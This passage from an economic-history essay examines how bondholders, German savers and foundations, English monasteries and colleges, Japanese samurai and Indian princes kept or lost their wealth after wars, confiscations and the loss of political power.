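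After earlier wars, lenders who waited had usually recovered their losses. Britain left the gold standard in 1797, during the wars with France, and returned to it in 1821 at the old value of the pound. The United States did the same, leaving gold during the Civil War and returning in 1879. Prices fell back, and lenders' fixed payments regained their purchasing power. Britain returned to gold at the old value again in 1925 but gave up after six years, and since then no British government has tried to bring prices back to an earlier level.

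There is an economic argument for making bondholders pay for a war. Very high taxes on wages discourage work just when the country needs it, while a one-off loss on bonds that people already own does not. But lenders may learn to expect such losses and demand higher interest in advance. Jiang and his co-authors describe this as a choice between insuring taxpayers and protecting bondholders, and governments in both countries repeatedly chose to insure taxpayers.

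Bondholders also did badly compared with other owners. By the fourth year of a war, government bonds had fallen about 23 percent behind shares and more than 30 percent behind housing. They had also fallen about 30 percent behind economic growth, so bondholders' share of national wealth shrank even when their country won.

Jiang and his co-authors chose to study Britain and the United States because the two countries have supplied the world's safest debt for most of three centuries. Investors consider that debt safe partly because both states survived and won nearly all of their major wars. The pair is therefore a favourable sample, and evidence about lending to losing states has to come from other countries.

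### Germany from 1914 to 1948

German law steered the most cautious owners into the assets that later did worst. Under the Civil Code that took effect in 1900, guardians could put the money of orphans and other wards into mortgages on German land, bonds of the Reich (the national state) or the German states, or approved municipal bonds, mortgage bonds and savings banks. They needed a court's permission to buy shares. Germans called the approved investments *mündelsicher*, "safe for wards", and the officials who supervised charitable foundations generally expected the foundations to follow the same rules.

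The rules were reasonable given the evidence at the time. Many German shares had collapsed in the crash of 1873, while the mark had been tied to gold since the 1870s and had kept its value well. A mortgage also gave the lender a claim on a particular field or house. But every investment on the list was a promise to pay a fixed number of marks, so spreading money across all of them did not protect an owner against a fall in the mark's value.

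The German Reich stopped exchanging marks for gold in August 1914. It paid for the war mostly by borrowing, and its nine war loans raised nearly 100 billion marks from the public. Trustees could buy them because Reich bonds were on the list of approved trustee investments. After its defeat, Germany owed reparations and ran large deficits, which the central bank covered by printing money.

A dollar cost 4.20 marks in July 1914 and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923. An endowment of 100,000 marks, which was worth nearly $24,000 before the war and could have supported several scholarships, was by then worth about two millionths of a cent.

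For most of this time German courts held that one mark was equal to any other, so many creditors lost their claims when debtors repaid the full amount in paper marks. A farmer who had borrowed 10,000 marks in gold, for example, could repay 10,000 marks in paper that wouldn't buy a loaf of bread, and the lender had to release the mortgage.

In late November 1923, two weeks after a new currency appeared, Germany's highest court ruled that good faith could require a debtor to pay more than the face value of an old mortgage. Creditors organised and demanded that their claims be restored in full. The government feared the cost, above all because the Reich was the largest debtor. In July 1925 parliament passed two laws that restored a fraction of the old claims, on very different terms for different creditors.

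Mortgage lenders got back 25 percent of the original gold value of their loans, but had to wait until 1932 for the principal. The law also reopened mortgages that borrowers had paid off since June 1922. Savings banks had to restore at least 12.5 percent of old deposits. Long-term holders of Reich bonds also got 12.5 percent, but a lottery decided when each of them would be paid over the next thirty years. People who had bought their bonds since July 1920 were presumed to be speculators and got 2.5 percent and no interest. Ordinary bank balances got nothing.

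| Pre-war claim for 1,000 marks | Value under the laws of 1925, in Reichsmarks | Value after the reform of 1948, in Deutschmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 250 | 25 |
| Savings bank deposit | at least 125 | about 8 |
| Reich bond, same owner since before July 1920 | 125, paid by lottery | nothing at first on the unpaid part |
| Reich bond, bought later | 25 | nothing at first |

The last column assumes that the owner still had the claim in 1948 or had lent the money again in the same form. It is not adjusted for the rise in prices since 1914, so the true losses were larger.

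Unlike the first loss, the second built up while official prices hardly rose. The Nazi government froze prices and wages in 1936 and rationed almost everything during the war. People had little to spend their money on, so they left it in savings banks and insurance policies, and the banks and insurers lent it to the Reich. A historian who measured savings against official prices would conclude that German savers were doing quite well until the end of the war, even though the state had already spent their money and had nothing to back its promise to repay it.

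In June 1948 the western occupying powers replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutschmark. Savers eventually received 6.50 new marks for every 100 old ones. The reform cut mortgages and most other private debts to a tenth and did not convert the debts of the Reich. West German laws of the 1950s later gave long-standing savers and holders of Reich bonds some compensation.

Owners of houses, land and factories in the western zones kept them, but in 1952 West Germany imposed a levy that in principle took half of what each owner had held in 1948. The money went to compensate refugees and others who had lost property. Spreading the payments over thirty years of fast growth and moderate inflation made the levy far easier to bear than a cut of nine-tenths.

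### What happened to the foundations

Foundations are the German owners most like the Fuggerei. They were meant to last forever, they lived on the income from their capital, and many held only the investments that the rules allowed. All the foundations that existed in 1914, followed to 1950, would be an excellent cohort. But Germany had no national register of foundations at the time, so any national total is an estimate, and comparing estimates can't show why a foundation disappeared.

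Inflation was only one of the reasons German foundations disappeared. Many that still existed after 1923 had too little income to operate, and cities merged large numbers of them into collective funds. The Nazis then expropriated Jewish foundations by dissolving them or seizing their assets. After 1945 the Communist authorities in the east closed or absorbed many more. A before-and-after count would combine all these losses, and it would include as survivors foundations that still had a name and a board but no money.

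Individual cases show how much depended on what a foundation owned. The University of Frankfurt opened in 1914 on endowments from wealthy citizens, many of them Jewish. Inflation destroyed most of that capital within a decade, and the city and the Prussian state had to take over the university's costs. The university still exists, but it has not been able to live off its property since 1923.

Real assets protected foundations against inflation but not against confiscation. The Fugger foundations still had their land and forests after the hyperinflation, and did not need the 1925 law to restore their value. The Carl Zeiss Foundation in Jena also kept its main assets, an optical company and a glassworks. But Jena was later in the Soviet zone, and in 1948 the authorities there took both businesses without compensation.

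### Were lenders usually inflated away?

The claim is plainly too strong for foreign lenders. Their loans were repayable in pounds or dollars, a default typically cost them less than half of what they were owed, and those who spread their money widely came out well ahead. The claim is also too strong for the average British or American war, because a loss of 14 percent in four years is heavy but leaves savings with most of their value.

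The claim is much stronger for domestic lenders in the first half of the twentieth century. A rough test is to see what had happened by 1950 to a sum fixed in 1914 in the currency of each of that year's eight great powers (Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Italy, Japan and the United States). Russia had repudiated its debts. Austria-Hungary had broken up, and hyperinflation had destroyed the money of both Austria and Hungary. Germany had wiped out its savers twice. In France, Italy and Japan, inflation had cut the sum's purchasing power to about a hundredth or less. Even in Britain it had fallen by about two-thirds, and in the United States by more than half.

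In all eight countries, a lender who spent his interest and kept only the original sum lost most of his capital, and in six he lost nearly all of it. This is a real cohort, but, as with the stock markets, two world wars caused most of the losses, so the cases are far from independent. Great powers also fight more wars than other countries, so a lender in Sweden or Switzerland could reasonably have expected to do better.

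How well lenders to governments did depends heavily on the dates chosen. British prices in 1914 were about the same as in 1821, so a family that lived on government bonds for those ninety-three years lost almost nothing to inflation. The German legislators of 1900 more or less judged the safety of bonds by that record, which came from the best century lenders have had.

Whether a fortune lasts also depends on how much its owner spends. British inflation has averaged 1.7 percent a year since 1729. At that rate, a fixed sum loses 57 percent of its value in fifty years, even without a war or crisis. Over the same three centuries, British government bonds returned about 4 percent a year before inflation and, compounded, about 2 percent after it. On average, a rentier could therefore have maintained the real value of his capital by spending half his income and saving the rest. If he needed all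 his income to live on, that value slowly fell.

British lenders lost 61 percent between 1913 and 1920 under a government that won the First World War, kept its constitution and went on paying their interest. The loss of a protector therefore may not explain these losses, even though French holders of Russian bonds had lent to a regime that fell and German savers had lent to states that lost two wars.

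## English monasteries and university colleges, 1535 to 1553

By 1540 England had no monasteries, though ten years earlier they had held the country's oldest fortunes. St Augustine's Abbey in Canterbury had held land for more than 900 years, through Viking raids, the Norman Conquest and several civil wars. In 1530, someone arguing that owners without armies can keep their property could have cited the abbey as evidence.

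Historians can follow the whole group because royal officials listed it shortly before the king took its land. In 1534 Parliament made Henry VIII head of the English Church in place of the pope and gave him a tenth of all church income every year. To assess the tax, he ordered a survey in 1535, the *Valor Ecclesiasticus* ("church valuation"). The list does not favour survivors, because its compilers wanted to know what each house could pay and finished before Parliament had voted to close any. Peyton (2020), in *The Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, calls it "remarkably complete". The historian Alexander Savine's 1909 study of about 550 endowed monasteries and nunneries found serious omissions in places, but he thought the survey deserved more confidence than doubt, according to a review in The Spectator (1910).

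Historic England puts the houses' total income at £160,000 a year, three times what the king received from his own estates. Much of it was rent, and the rest came from tithes (a tenth of what parishioners produced), pilgrims and bequests. The monks prayed for the souls of the families who had given them land, which most people in 1500 considered valuable work, but many took almost as little part in managing that land as shareholders take in running a company.

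### Four reasons for taking property

Early in 1536 Parliament gave the king every religious house with an income of £200 a year or less. The preamble to the Act condemned the "manifest sin, vicious, carnal and abominable living" of small communities and praised the larger monasteries, where religion was "right well kept". Income was a strange way to judge vice, but it was convenient because the government had just finished a survey of incomes.

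More than 300 houses fell under the limit, and Henry reprieved 60 or 70 of them, many in return for a large payment. BiblicalTraining's *Dissolution of The Monasteries* counts 243 closures. The reprieved houses were also gone within four years of 1537, although their survival that year would have suggested that prudence protected owners.

Royal agents closed the larger monasteries without a law ordering it, by persuading or frightening their abbots into surrendering them. In 1539 Parliament confirmed the king's title with an Act that described the surrenders as made "without constraint, coaction, or compulsion" and also covered any house that surrendered later. That autumn Henry had the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester executed for treason and took their abbeys as forfeit. According to EBSCO's *Henry VIII Dissolves the Monasteries*, nearly 250 houses surrendered, the last on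 23 March 1540.

The government then turned to chantries, endowments that paid a priest to say masses for a dead person's soul. Kitching (1980), in *London and Middlesex Chantry Certificate, 1548*, explains how two successive Acts differed. In 1545 Parliament, alleging that people were misusing these endowments, let Henry investigate them and take over those that were badly run. That Act lapsed when he died in January 1547, leaving land worth £600 a year to pay for prayers for his soul. By the end of that year the advisers of his ten-year-old son, Edward VI, had persuaded Parliament to dissolve the chantries outright, on the ground that prayers for the dead were superstitious.

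Parliament had now cited vice, consent, mismanagement and superstition in turn, and the Crown had received the property each time. Being rich and well behaved would have protected an abbot for only about three years after the Act of 1536, although he could have inferred from the Act that it would let him keep his abbey.

### Compensation

The Act of 1536 promised pensions only to the heads of the smaller houses. Other monks could move to a larger monastery or take a licence to work as ordinary priests. When the larger houses surrendered, the Crown gave nearly all their members pensions for life, typically £5 or £6 a year for a monk, less for a nun and far more for an abbot. A London chantry priest, by comparison, usually earned £6 13s 4d a year.

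Suppose ten monks lived on an endowment with a net income of £100 a year. The Crown usually sold such land for twenty times its yearly income, so the endowment was worth £2,000. If the Crown paid the monks pensions of £55 a year in total, and all ten lived for another twenty years, the pensions would be worth about £685 at 5 percent interest, and the monks would have lost about two-thirds of the endowment's value. Prices also rose by more than half between 1540 and 1560, while the pensions stayed the same.

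People with claims on the monasteries did much better than the monks. Parliament kept tenants' ordinary leases in force and made the king responsible for the smaller houses' debts. It also protected corrodies, which were rights to food and lodging in a monastery that people often bought for their old age. A corrody holder was more passive than any abbot, yet his claim survived when the abbey that owed it was taken. But Parliament expressly excluded the heirs of founders and donors from this protection, and it cancelled many of the favourable leases that abbots had granted in their last year.

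Chantry priests also received pensions, which could not exceed their previous income. Kitching counts 383 lesser clergy in London whose jobs were at risk in 1548, and only a handful kept them. The city's trading companies argued that they paid chantry priests out of general funds, so no particular land belonged to the chantries. The Crown disagreed and made the companies buy the property back.

### The new owners

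Peyton describes the closure of the monasteries as the largest single transfer of wealth in England since the Norman Conquest. The closures more than doubled the Crown's income, according to Christian History Institute's *Destroying the Monasteries*. Thomas Cromwell, the minister who managed the closures, had meant the land to provide a permanent income. After Cromwell's execution in 1540, Henry VIII needed money for wars in France and Scotland and began selling the land quickly. By 1547 he had disposed of land yielding £90,000 a year, mostly to nobles and gentry, according to the encyclopedia article *Dissolution of the monasteries*.

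Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021) explain in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* that monastic land attracted buyers because it had rarely come on the market before and carried relatively few of the customary tenancies that limited what landlords could do elsewhere. They find that the gentry grew and farming became more productive in parishes where monasteries had owned land. Although Henry could not have foreseen the higher yields, he could sell to people who expected to earn more from the land than the monks had.

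The sales also made the confiscation very hard to reverse. Henry's Catholic daughter Mary became queen in 1553 and soon restored the authority of the pope, the monks' old protector. But landowners in Parliament insisted on keeping what they had bought, and the pope's representative agreed. Mary revived a few monasteries, mainly with land that the Crown still held.

### How the colleges escaped

Like the monasteries, the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge lived mainly on rents from land that donors had given for prayer and study. The Act of 1545 applied to colleges as well as chantries, so in principle Henry VIII could have taken them all.

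Henry VIII appointed twenty-four commissions for the rest of the country in February 1546. The surveyors at Cambridge were Matthew Parker, John Redman and William May, each the head of a college there, so the colleges were in effect valuing themselves. Their survey, now in the National Archives, lists fifteen colleges and four Cambridge chantries. The accounts showed nearly all the colleges spending more than their regular income. Parker later recalled that Henry read a summary and remarked that he knew of nobody else in the kingdom who lived so decently on so little land. The story may well be true, though Parker had good reason to tell it.

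Rex (2022), in *The University of Cambridge and the Chantries Act of 1545*, shows that the dates do not fit the story that Cambridge scholars appealed to Henry's last wife, Katherine Parr, and that she persuaded him to spare the colleges and found a new one. The king's letter authorising a separate Cambridge survey is dated 16 January 1546, while the university's surviving appeals to Henry and his secretary William Paget date from 13 February. The queen replied on 26 February that Henry would "rather advance learning and erect new occasion thereof" than ruin the colleges. By then he had decided to found Trinity College in Cambridge and Christ Church in Oxford, an idea Rex thinks he had probably had since the middle of 1545.

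The University of Cambridge traces the Parr story to an 1884 history by J. B. Mullinger, a college librarian who had misread and misdated his sources. Historians repeated the story for more than a century. Both it and the Fugger foundations' account of their negotiations with Bavaria explain a survivor's success by the survivor's own skill.

Rex finds that the colleges had help, mostly from courtiers who acted without being asked. Anthony Denny, a former student of St John's College, was one of the king's closest attendants and helped control the stamp that reproduced Henry's signature. The letter of 16 January carried that stamp. Edward North ran the Court of Augmentations, the office that managed confiscated church land. The university's accounts record a present of a large pike, a tench, a swan and some wine for North and a colleague.

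College fellows seem to have felt unsafe. St John's elected four new fellows in March 1545, none in 1546 and ten in March 1547, after Henry's death. In December 1547 Parliament expressly exempted the colleges of both universities from the second chantry Act, along with Eton, Winchester and St George's Chapel at Windsor.

### How many kept their endowments

Fourteen monasteries became cathedrals and kept many of their monks as staff. EBSCO counts two more that survived briefly as places of education. Of the fifteen Cambridge colleges in the survey, thirteen continued, and Henry merged the other two, Michaelhouse and King's Hall, into Trinity. Oxford's twelve colleges all continued, not counting the one he was turning into Christ Church.

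| Owners | Number at the start | Kept their endowment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monasteries and nunneries, 1535 | about 550 | 14, as cathedrals | 2.5% |
| Chantries, 1547 | at least 2,374 | almost none | about 0% |
| Colleges of priests outside the universities, 1547 | about 93 | 3 | 3% |
| University colleges, 1546 | 27 | 25, and 2 merged into Trinity | 93% to 100% |

The first row is based on a list made in advance. The figures for chantries and for colleges outside the universities are rougher, because they start from a traditional count of what the Crown dissolved, which Christian History Institute considers too low. They also omit endowments that people had hidden or redirected. For example, the London parish of St James Garlickhithe had moved money meant for a church lamp to poor relief two and a half years before the survey of 1548. Counting institutions also gives a chantry with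 one priest as much weight as Westminster Abbey. Several of the fourteen new cathedrals had been among the richest monasteries, so the share of monastic income that survived was well above 2.5 percent.

The old colleges that are rich today have lived on rents and investments for 500 years or more, and someone who looks only at them will find hardly any losses. Adding the monasteries and the colleges outside the universities lowers the share that kept their endowments to about 7 percent, and adding the chantries lowers it to below 2 percent.

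Some of the surviving colleges are rich partly because other owners lost their land. Henry VIII endowed Trinity, now the wealthiest college in Cambridge, largely with former monastic property. Christ Church began as a project of his earlier minister Cardinal Wolsey, who closed more than twenty small monasteries in the 1520s to pay for it. Neither college is good evidence that endowments are safe, because both were funded partly with property taken from other endowed institutions.

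Nearly all the closures came between 1536 and 1540, when the loss rate was above 50 percent a year. For an abbey founded soon after the Norman Conquest, a 97.5 percent chance of closure spread evenly over 470 years would have been a loss rate of about 0.8 percent a year. After four and a half centuries of mostly safe ownership, the monks had almost no warning, and owning land in many counties could not protect them from a law that applied to all of them.

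### Friends at court or useful work

Both the colleges and the monasteries had friends at court. Thirty abbots sat in Parliament, which passed the laws that took their land, and many houses paid fees to Cromwell. The descendants of founders often still acted as patrons and had the power to protect the monks, but they gained more by letting a house close, because they could then apply to buy its estate and had a good chance of getting it.

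The pope could not help the monasteries either. Catholic Online's *Suppression of English Monasteries under Henry VIII* reports that people had called the monks "the great standing army of Rome", a reputation that became dangerous once the king broke with Rome. Henry closed even the houses that had sworn to accept him as head of the Church, as most had.

Some evidence suggests that the Crown favoured the universities before their fate was settled, but it does not show that they were safe. In 1536, after both universities had lobbied against the new church taxes, Parliament exempted them and introduced royal lecturers. Crumb, in *Thomas Cromwell and the English Universities*, argues that the greatest threat to them came in the 1530s, not in 1545. Henry executed Cambridge's chancellor, John Fisher, in 1535, and the university promptly elected Cromwell to replace him. That choice looks shrewd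 now, but the monasteries' payments to Cromwell did little to protect them.

The other explanation for the colleges' survival is that they trained clergy, lawyers and officials the government needed. If Henry had closed them, he would have had to pay for that training some other way. The chantry Act of 1547 supports this explanation, because commissioners could preserve endowments that paid for a grammar school, a preacher, the poor or a sea wall, while they took those that paid for masses. However, many of the schools received a fixed yearly payment in place of their land, and inflation reduced the value of that payment.

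The government also decided for itself what counted as useful. In London, the parishioners of St Mary Woolchurch said that at Easter "all the priests we have do not suffice", but Kitching finds that the commissioners recommended extra clergy for only two parishes across the city and did not single out any school for preservation. Oxford's five colleges for monks and canons closed along with the religious houses that supported them. A similar college in Cambridge reopened in 1542 as Magdalene because the Lord Chancellor, Thomas Audley, took it up. Its work was much like that of the Oxford colleges, so a protector probably made the difference. But Audley appeared only after the monks had gone, so the case is a poor test of a protector's influence.

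The colleges' usefulness and their lobbying are hard to separate as explanations for their survival, because protectors such as Denny and Paget were able to help Cambridge partly because it had educated them. Usefulness probably mattered more, since Henry was already planning two new colleges before the appeals arrived. If so, the colleges' survival is weak evidence about owners who do nothing. Even owners who do work can lose their property, as the chantries did. Their priests were still saying the masses that donors had paid for when the government decided that the masses were worthless.

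Lay landlords held more land at the end of this period than at the start. Many of them served the Crown as magistrates or soldiers, so they were not simply idle owners. Their widows did neither, yet generally kept their rents.

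## Japan's samurai and India's princes after they gave up power

The English monks had no bargain with the king who took their land. Japan's government in the 1870s and India's in the 1940s, by contrast, each promised a ruling class an income in return for its power. Both governments listed the recipients before anyone knew whether the payments would last, so the two cases come close to a direct test of whether ownership survives the loss of power.

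### From rice to bonds

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors and officials. The Stanford political economist Saumitra Jha, interviewed in *Saumitra Jha On Using Finance To Build Social Cohesion* (Singh, 2026), puts their number in 1868 at about 1.8 million, or 5 percent of the population. A samurai household received a hereditary stipend from its lord, measured in koku of rice. One koku, about 180 litres, could support a person for a year, and stipends ranged from a few koku to thousands. Many samurai worked as officials, but few were involved in growing the rice.

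In 1868 samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and formed a government in the emperor's name. In 1871 this government abolished the domains, the roughly 260 territories that the lords ruled, and took over their taxes, debts and the stipends they owed their samurai. The lords moved to Tokyo without a fight. Samurai Archives reports that stipends soon took up as much as half of state revenue.

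Conscription began in 1873 and made the samurai much easier to do without. That December the government taxed their stipends and offered to buy out anyone who received less than 100 koku. According to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)*, volunteers received half the price in cash and half in government certificates. The government paid six years' income for a hereditary stipend. It opened the offer to all samurai in 1874, and about a third of those eligible accepted.

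In 1876 the Japanese government made the exchange of stipends for bonds compulsory. According to *Samurai disestablished*, a history of the reform, the terms depended on the size of the stipend, which the government had by then converted from rice into yen. Multiplying the size of the bond by its interest rate shows how much of the old income remained.

| Yearly stipend | Face value of the bond | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old stipend |
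|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 years' stipend | 5% | 25% to 37.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 years' stipend | 6% | 46.5% to 66% |
| Less than 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 years' stipend | 7% | 80.5% to 98% |

The poorest samurai therefore kept almost all of their income in money terms, while the greatest lords lost three-quarters of theirs. The compulsory terms were also better for small holders than the voluntary ones. A poor samurai who accepted the voluntary terms in 1874 received six years' stipend, while one who waited to be forced received up to fourteen years'.

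About 35,000 samurai did better still. Most of them came from Satsuma, the southern domain that had supplied many of the new government's leaders and many of its angriest opponents. They held stipends that Satsuma had allowed them to buy and sell. The government replaced these with ten years' income at 10 percent interest, so they lost nothing in money terms.

About 313,500 people received bonds with a total face value of about 174 million yen. *Swords into Bank Shares* (Jha 2012) gives 310,971 recipients but only 113 million yen, which may cover just part of the issue.

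### Lords and ordinary samurai

The 519 people with the largest stipends received almost a fifth of the bonds by value, which paid them an average of about 3,000 yen a year in interest. The 262,000 people with 7 percent bonds received an average of 29 yen, roughly a third of what an unskilled labourer in Tokyo could earn. A lord could live very comfortably after losing most of his income, especially since he no longer had to pay his retainers or his domain's debts. An ordinary samurai kept most of his stipend but often lost the official post that went with it.

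Inflation soon left the samurai even worse off. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, the government printed about 27 million yen to pay for the war, and new banks issued more notes. The price of rice rose from about 5.5 yen a koku in 1877 to more than 10 yen by 1880. Interest of 29 yen had bought enough rice for five people but now bought enough for fewer than three. Many samurai sold their bonds cheaply or lost the money in businesses they knew nothing about.

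The finance minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, then withdrew paper money from circulation, and by 1884 rice was back at roughly its 1877 price. Samurai who had managed to keep their bonds recovered their purchasing power, but those who had sold in 1880 did not. The government went on paying interest and drew lots to decide which bonds to repay first. It repaid the last of them in 1906, on schedule, when rice cost more than two and a half times as much as in 1877.

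The lords had enough money to wait for a return. In 1877 a group of 484 nobles put 17.8 million yen, mostly in bonds, into their own Fifteenth National Bank, the largest in Japan. Jha told Singh that the bank invested in railways and helped finance the war against the Satsuma rebels. Both investments would pay off only if Japan stayed united, so the lords had a reason to oppose any lord who wanted to break away.

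The lords' families kept much of their wealth for another fifty years. Then the Fifteenth Bank failed in 1927, and after the Second World War the families faced rapid inflation, a tax of up to 90 percent on the largest fortunes, and the land reform of 1946. By then the Japanese state had long since paid the bonds as promised.

### Did bonds and bank shares buy loyalty?

In *Swords into Bank Shares*, Jha argues that the bonds gave the samurai a stake in reform as well as compensation. In his model, people support a reform only if it raises the value of what they own. A warrior whose only asset is his privileges will fight to keep them, even if abolishing them would make the country richer. If he can exchange some of those privileges for a share in the country's future income, he may gain from the reform too. In the extreme case, where people can trade shares in every kind of asset, they all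 end up holding shares of the same national portfolio and so agree on any reform that increases its value.

Under a Japanese banking law, from 1876 the founders of a national bank could provide 80 percent of its capital in government bonds, which samurai held, and 20 percent in currency, which Jha says came from commoners. He counts seven bank branches in 1876 and 150 in 1878. The banks lent to local merchants, so samurai shareholders earned more when the merchants did well. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Financial Innovation Helped Start the English Civil War*, Jha says former samurai who had become bankers "didn't want to go around marauding."

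He tests the idea most thoroughly on seventeenth-century England, using the investments and backgrounds of 548 members of the Parliament that fought Charles I. Three-quarters of members with shares in overseas trading companies supported parliamentary control of the government, compared with half of those without. Investors might have differed in other ways, so he compares members with similar land, religion and family ties to the court. Among those who were not merchants, owning shares still raised support for Parliament by about 25 percentage points. He also uses the chance timing of men's births. Francis Drake's raids on Spanish shipping set off a craze for overseas investment in 1585, and men who came of age just afterwards were more likely to buy shares than men slightly older.

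Under the same theory, owners favour whichever government will protect their particular assets. English shareholders had a reason to fight the king because he controlled rights to overseas trade, so the theory predicts rebellion in England and peace in Japan.

The 2012 version has only counts and dates for Japan, and a comparison of how many samurai different domains had and how heavily they taxed commoners. Jha (2024) lists a fuller study of Japan, with Kris Mitchener and Masanori Takashima, as work in progress, and he told Singh in 2026 that it was still under way.

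In 1878 former samurai and nobles held 30.6 million yen of bank stock, 78 percent of the total, while commoners held 8.9 million. The samurai and noble shareholders numbered only 29,360, fewer than one in ten of those who had received bonds. More than half of the 30.6 million yen was the nobles' stake in the Fifteenth Bank. Without that stake, the average samurai shareholder had about 440 yen in bank stock. Bank shares can't have directly pacified the samurai who owned none, although their bonds gave them some stake in the new state.

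The timing of the revolts also doesn't show why they ended. Samurai in several western towns rebelled in the autumn of 1876, soon after the compulsory exchange, and the Satsuma rebellion followed within months, although Satsuma's samurai had been given the best terms. A largely conscript army crushed that rebellion in September 1877. Most of the new banks opened after that, so the banks, the army or both could have ended the revolts. A better test would compare similar samurai who received different amounts of bonds. This should be possible because samurai were spread so unevenly around the country that some districts received far more bonds per head than others.

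Former samurai later did well in business, government and the professions. One possible reason, discussed in Urquiola's *The last or lasting samurai?*, is that they were over-represented among secondary school and university graduates. As with the rich surnames of Florence, a family could pass on an education even after selling all its bonds.

### The princes lose the British Crown

In 1947 hereditary princes ruled about two-fifths of the Indian subcontinent, in more than 550 states. The British Crown protected their thrones in return for their allegiance and control of their foreign relations. Some royal houses had kept their lands throughout British rule, which *The case for AI property rights* cites as evidence that conquerors don't always take everything. Britain ended its treaties with the princes when it left that August, so we can date the loss of their protector exactly.

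Most princes whose states lay inside the new India had by then signed instruments of accession, which handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Over the next two years the government persuaded them to hand over the rest. Vallabhbhai Patel, the deputy prime minister, offered each ruler a tax-free yearly sum, called a "privy purse", and let him keep his title, his private property and various privileges.

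Like Japan, India gave smaller rulers a larger share of what they had lost. The usual formula was 15 percent of the first 100,000 rupees of the state's yearly revenue, 10 percent of the next 400,000 and 7.5 percent of anything above that, up to a limit of a million rupees. The ruler of a state with revenue of 500,000 rupees received 55,000, or 11 percent, while the ruler of a state with revenue of 10 million received 767,500, less than 8 percent. Geographic Insights names six states whose rulers received more than a million, including Hyderabad, Mysore and Jaipur. Most of these larger sums were for the ruler's lifetime only, and his heir would receive less.

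The Nizam, who ruled Hyderabad, the richest princely state, refused to join India. In September 1948 the Indian army invaded, and his forces surrendered within five days. He had lost British protection and his army, yet he received the largest purse, 5 million rupees a year, and a ceremonial post as head of his former state. India may have been generous because other princes were still negotiating, or because it wanted to reassure the country's Muslims. His ability to resist can't explain these terms, because he had already been beaten.

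A government white paper put the total cost of the purses at 56 million rupees a year for 283 recipients, according to Time, which also quotes Patel's defence of "the small price we have paid for a bloodless revolution". Some rulers also handed over large cash reserves. In one new union of states, the interest on money from one ruler covered much of the cost of all the union's purses.

Patel told India's Constituent Assembly that nothing had compelled the princes to give up their states. This was hard to believe after India had taken Hyderabad by force, and most of the smaller rulers had neither an army nor a realistic chance of independence. But he also said that a guaranteed purse was the least India could offer in exchange for their power.

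The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the purses in Article 291 and made them a direct charge on the national treasury, so parliament didn't have to vote the money every year. But the guarantee had serious weaknesses. Another article barred the courts from hearing disputes over the princes' original agreements, and a third paid purses only to rulers whom the president recognised. A two-thirds majority in parliament could also change most of the constitution, including the guarantee.

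### How the purses ended

Politicians soon began to question the payments. The Rajya Sabha's *Political Pensions* (1953) records that a member of the upper house asked whether Hyderabad's chief minister had advised the Nizam to give up his money, and that the home minister told him to ask the chief minister. The purses stayed fixed in rupees while prices rose, slowly in the 1950s and then much faster. By 1971 a rupee bought a little over 40 percent of what it had in 1950.

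The total cost of the purses also fell as rulers died and their heirs received less. When the Nizam died in 1967, his grandson inherited a purse of 2 million rupees instead of 5 million. By 1970 the government was paying about 48 million rupees a year to some 280 rulers. The largest purse, Mysore's, was 2.6 million rupees a year, and the smallest was 192 rupees. Together the purses cost the central government less than 0.2 percent of its revenue.

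Money was therefore not the main problem. Some princes and their relatives had gone into politics, often in opposition to the ruling Congress party, and Congress lost many seats in the 1967 election. That June, a Congress committee passed a resolution calling for an end to the purses. In a Rajya Sabha debate the following month, a member welcomed the resolution, read from the Nizam's agreement and asked what the payments were for (Rajya Sabha, 1967).

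In May 1970 the government introduced a bill to amend the constitution. P. K. Deo, the former ruler of Kalahandi and an original party to the agreements, opposed it as a breach of them. According to the lower house's record (Lok Sabha, 1970), another member asked whether someone who received a purse should be allowed to object, and the speaker said he had every right to. The lower house passed the bill in September. In the upper house 149 members voted for it and 75 against, one vote short of two-thirds.

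The government at once tried another way, and on 6 September 1970 the president ordered that every prince "do cease to be recognised as the Ruler" of his state. Court Kutchehry's *H.H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jivaji Rao Scindia Bahadur of Gwalior and Others* reproduces the order sent to Gwalior and explains that these orders immediately stopped the princes' privy purses.

The rulers went to the Supreme Court and won on 15 December. In the main judgment in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, Shah (1970) held that the power to decide who was a state's ruler did not let the president abolish rulers altogether. The news reached the Lok Sabha, the lower house, the same day, and its *Supreme Court's Judgment on Derecognition of Princes Order* (1970) records cries of "Shame".

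Their victory lasted about a year. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, called an early election and campaigned against poverty and privilege, and in March 1971 her party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. That December, parliament passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which deleted the guarantee, abolished the purses and cancelled all claims to them. Some of the rulers challenged it, arguing that the agreements were contracts and part of the bargain on which India's unity rested, but the Supreme Court of India (1993) upheld the amendment.

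### What the princes kept

The amendment cancelled the princes' claim on the state, but they kept most of their private property. In the late 1940s, they and the government had drawn up lists of palaces, jewels, land and investments that separated each ruler's own property from the state's. Land reform and taxes later took a good deal of what remained. The ruler of Jaipur had turned his main residence into a hotel in 1957, and other princes did the same, so these palaces produced an income that did not depend on parliament.

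Private property could still be hard to keep together. The Nawab of Rampur's merger agreement had given him a tax-free purse of 700,000 rupees, and his throne had passed to one heir. But the Supreme Court of India (2019) ruled that his private property should be divided among his relatives under Muslim inheritance law. By then the purse had been gone for almost half a century, and his family had spent most of that time in court over the estate.

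In September 1948, shortly before Hyderabad surrendered to India, an official moved just over £1 million from the Nizam's government into a London account belonging to Pakistan's high commissioner. The bank froze the money when the Nizam objected, and nobody could spend any of it until 2019, when an English court awarded it to his grandsons and India, who had agreed to share it. By then it had grown to about £35 million, which roughly matched the rise in British prices.

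### What the promises were worth

The samurai's rice stipends lasted only five years after the national government took them over, but the bonds that replaced them lasted until 1906. India's constitutional guarantee of the princes' privy purses lasted just under twenty-two years.

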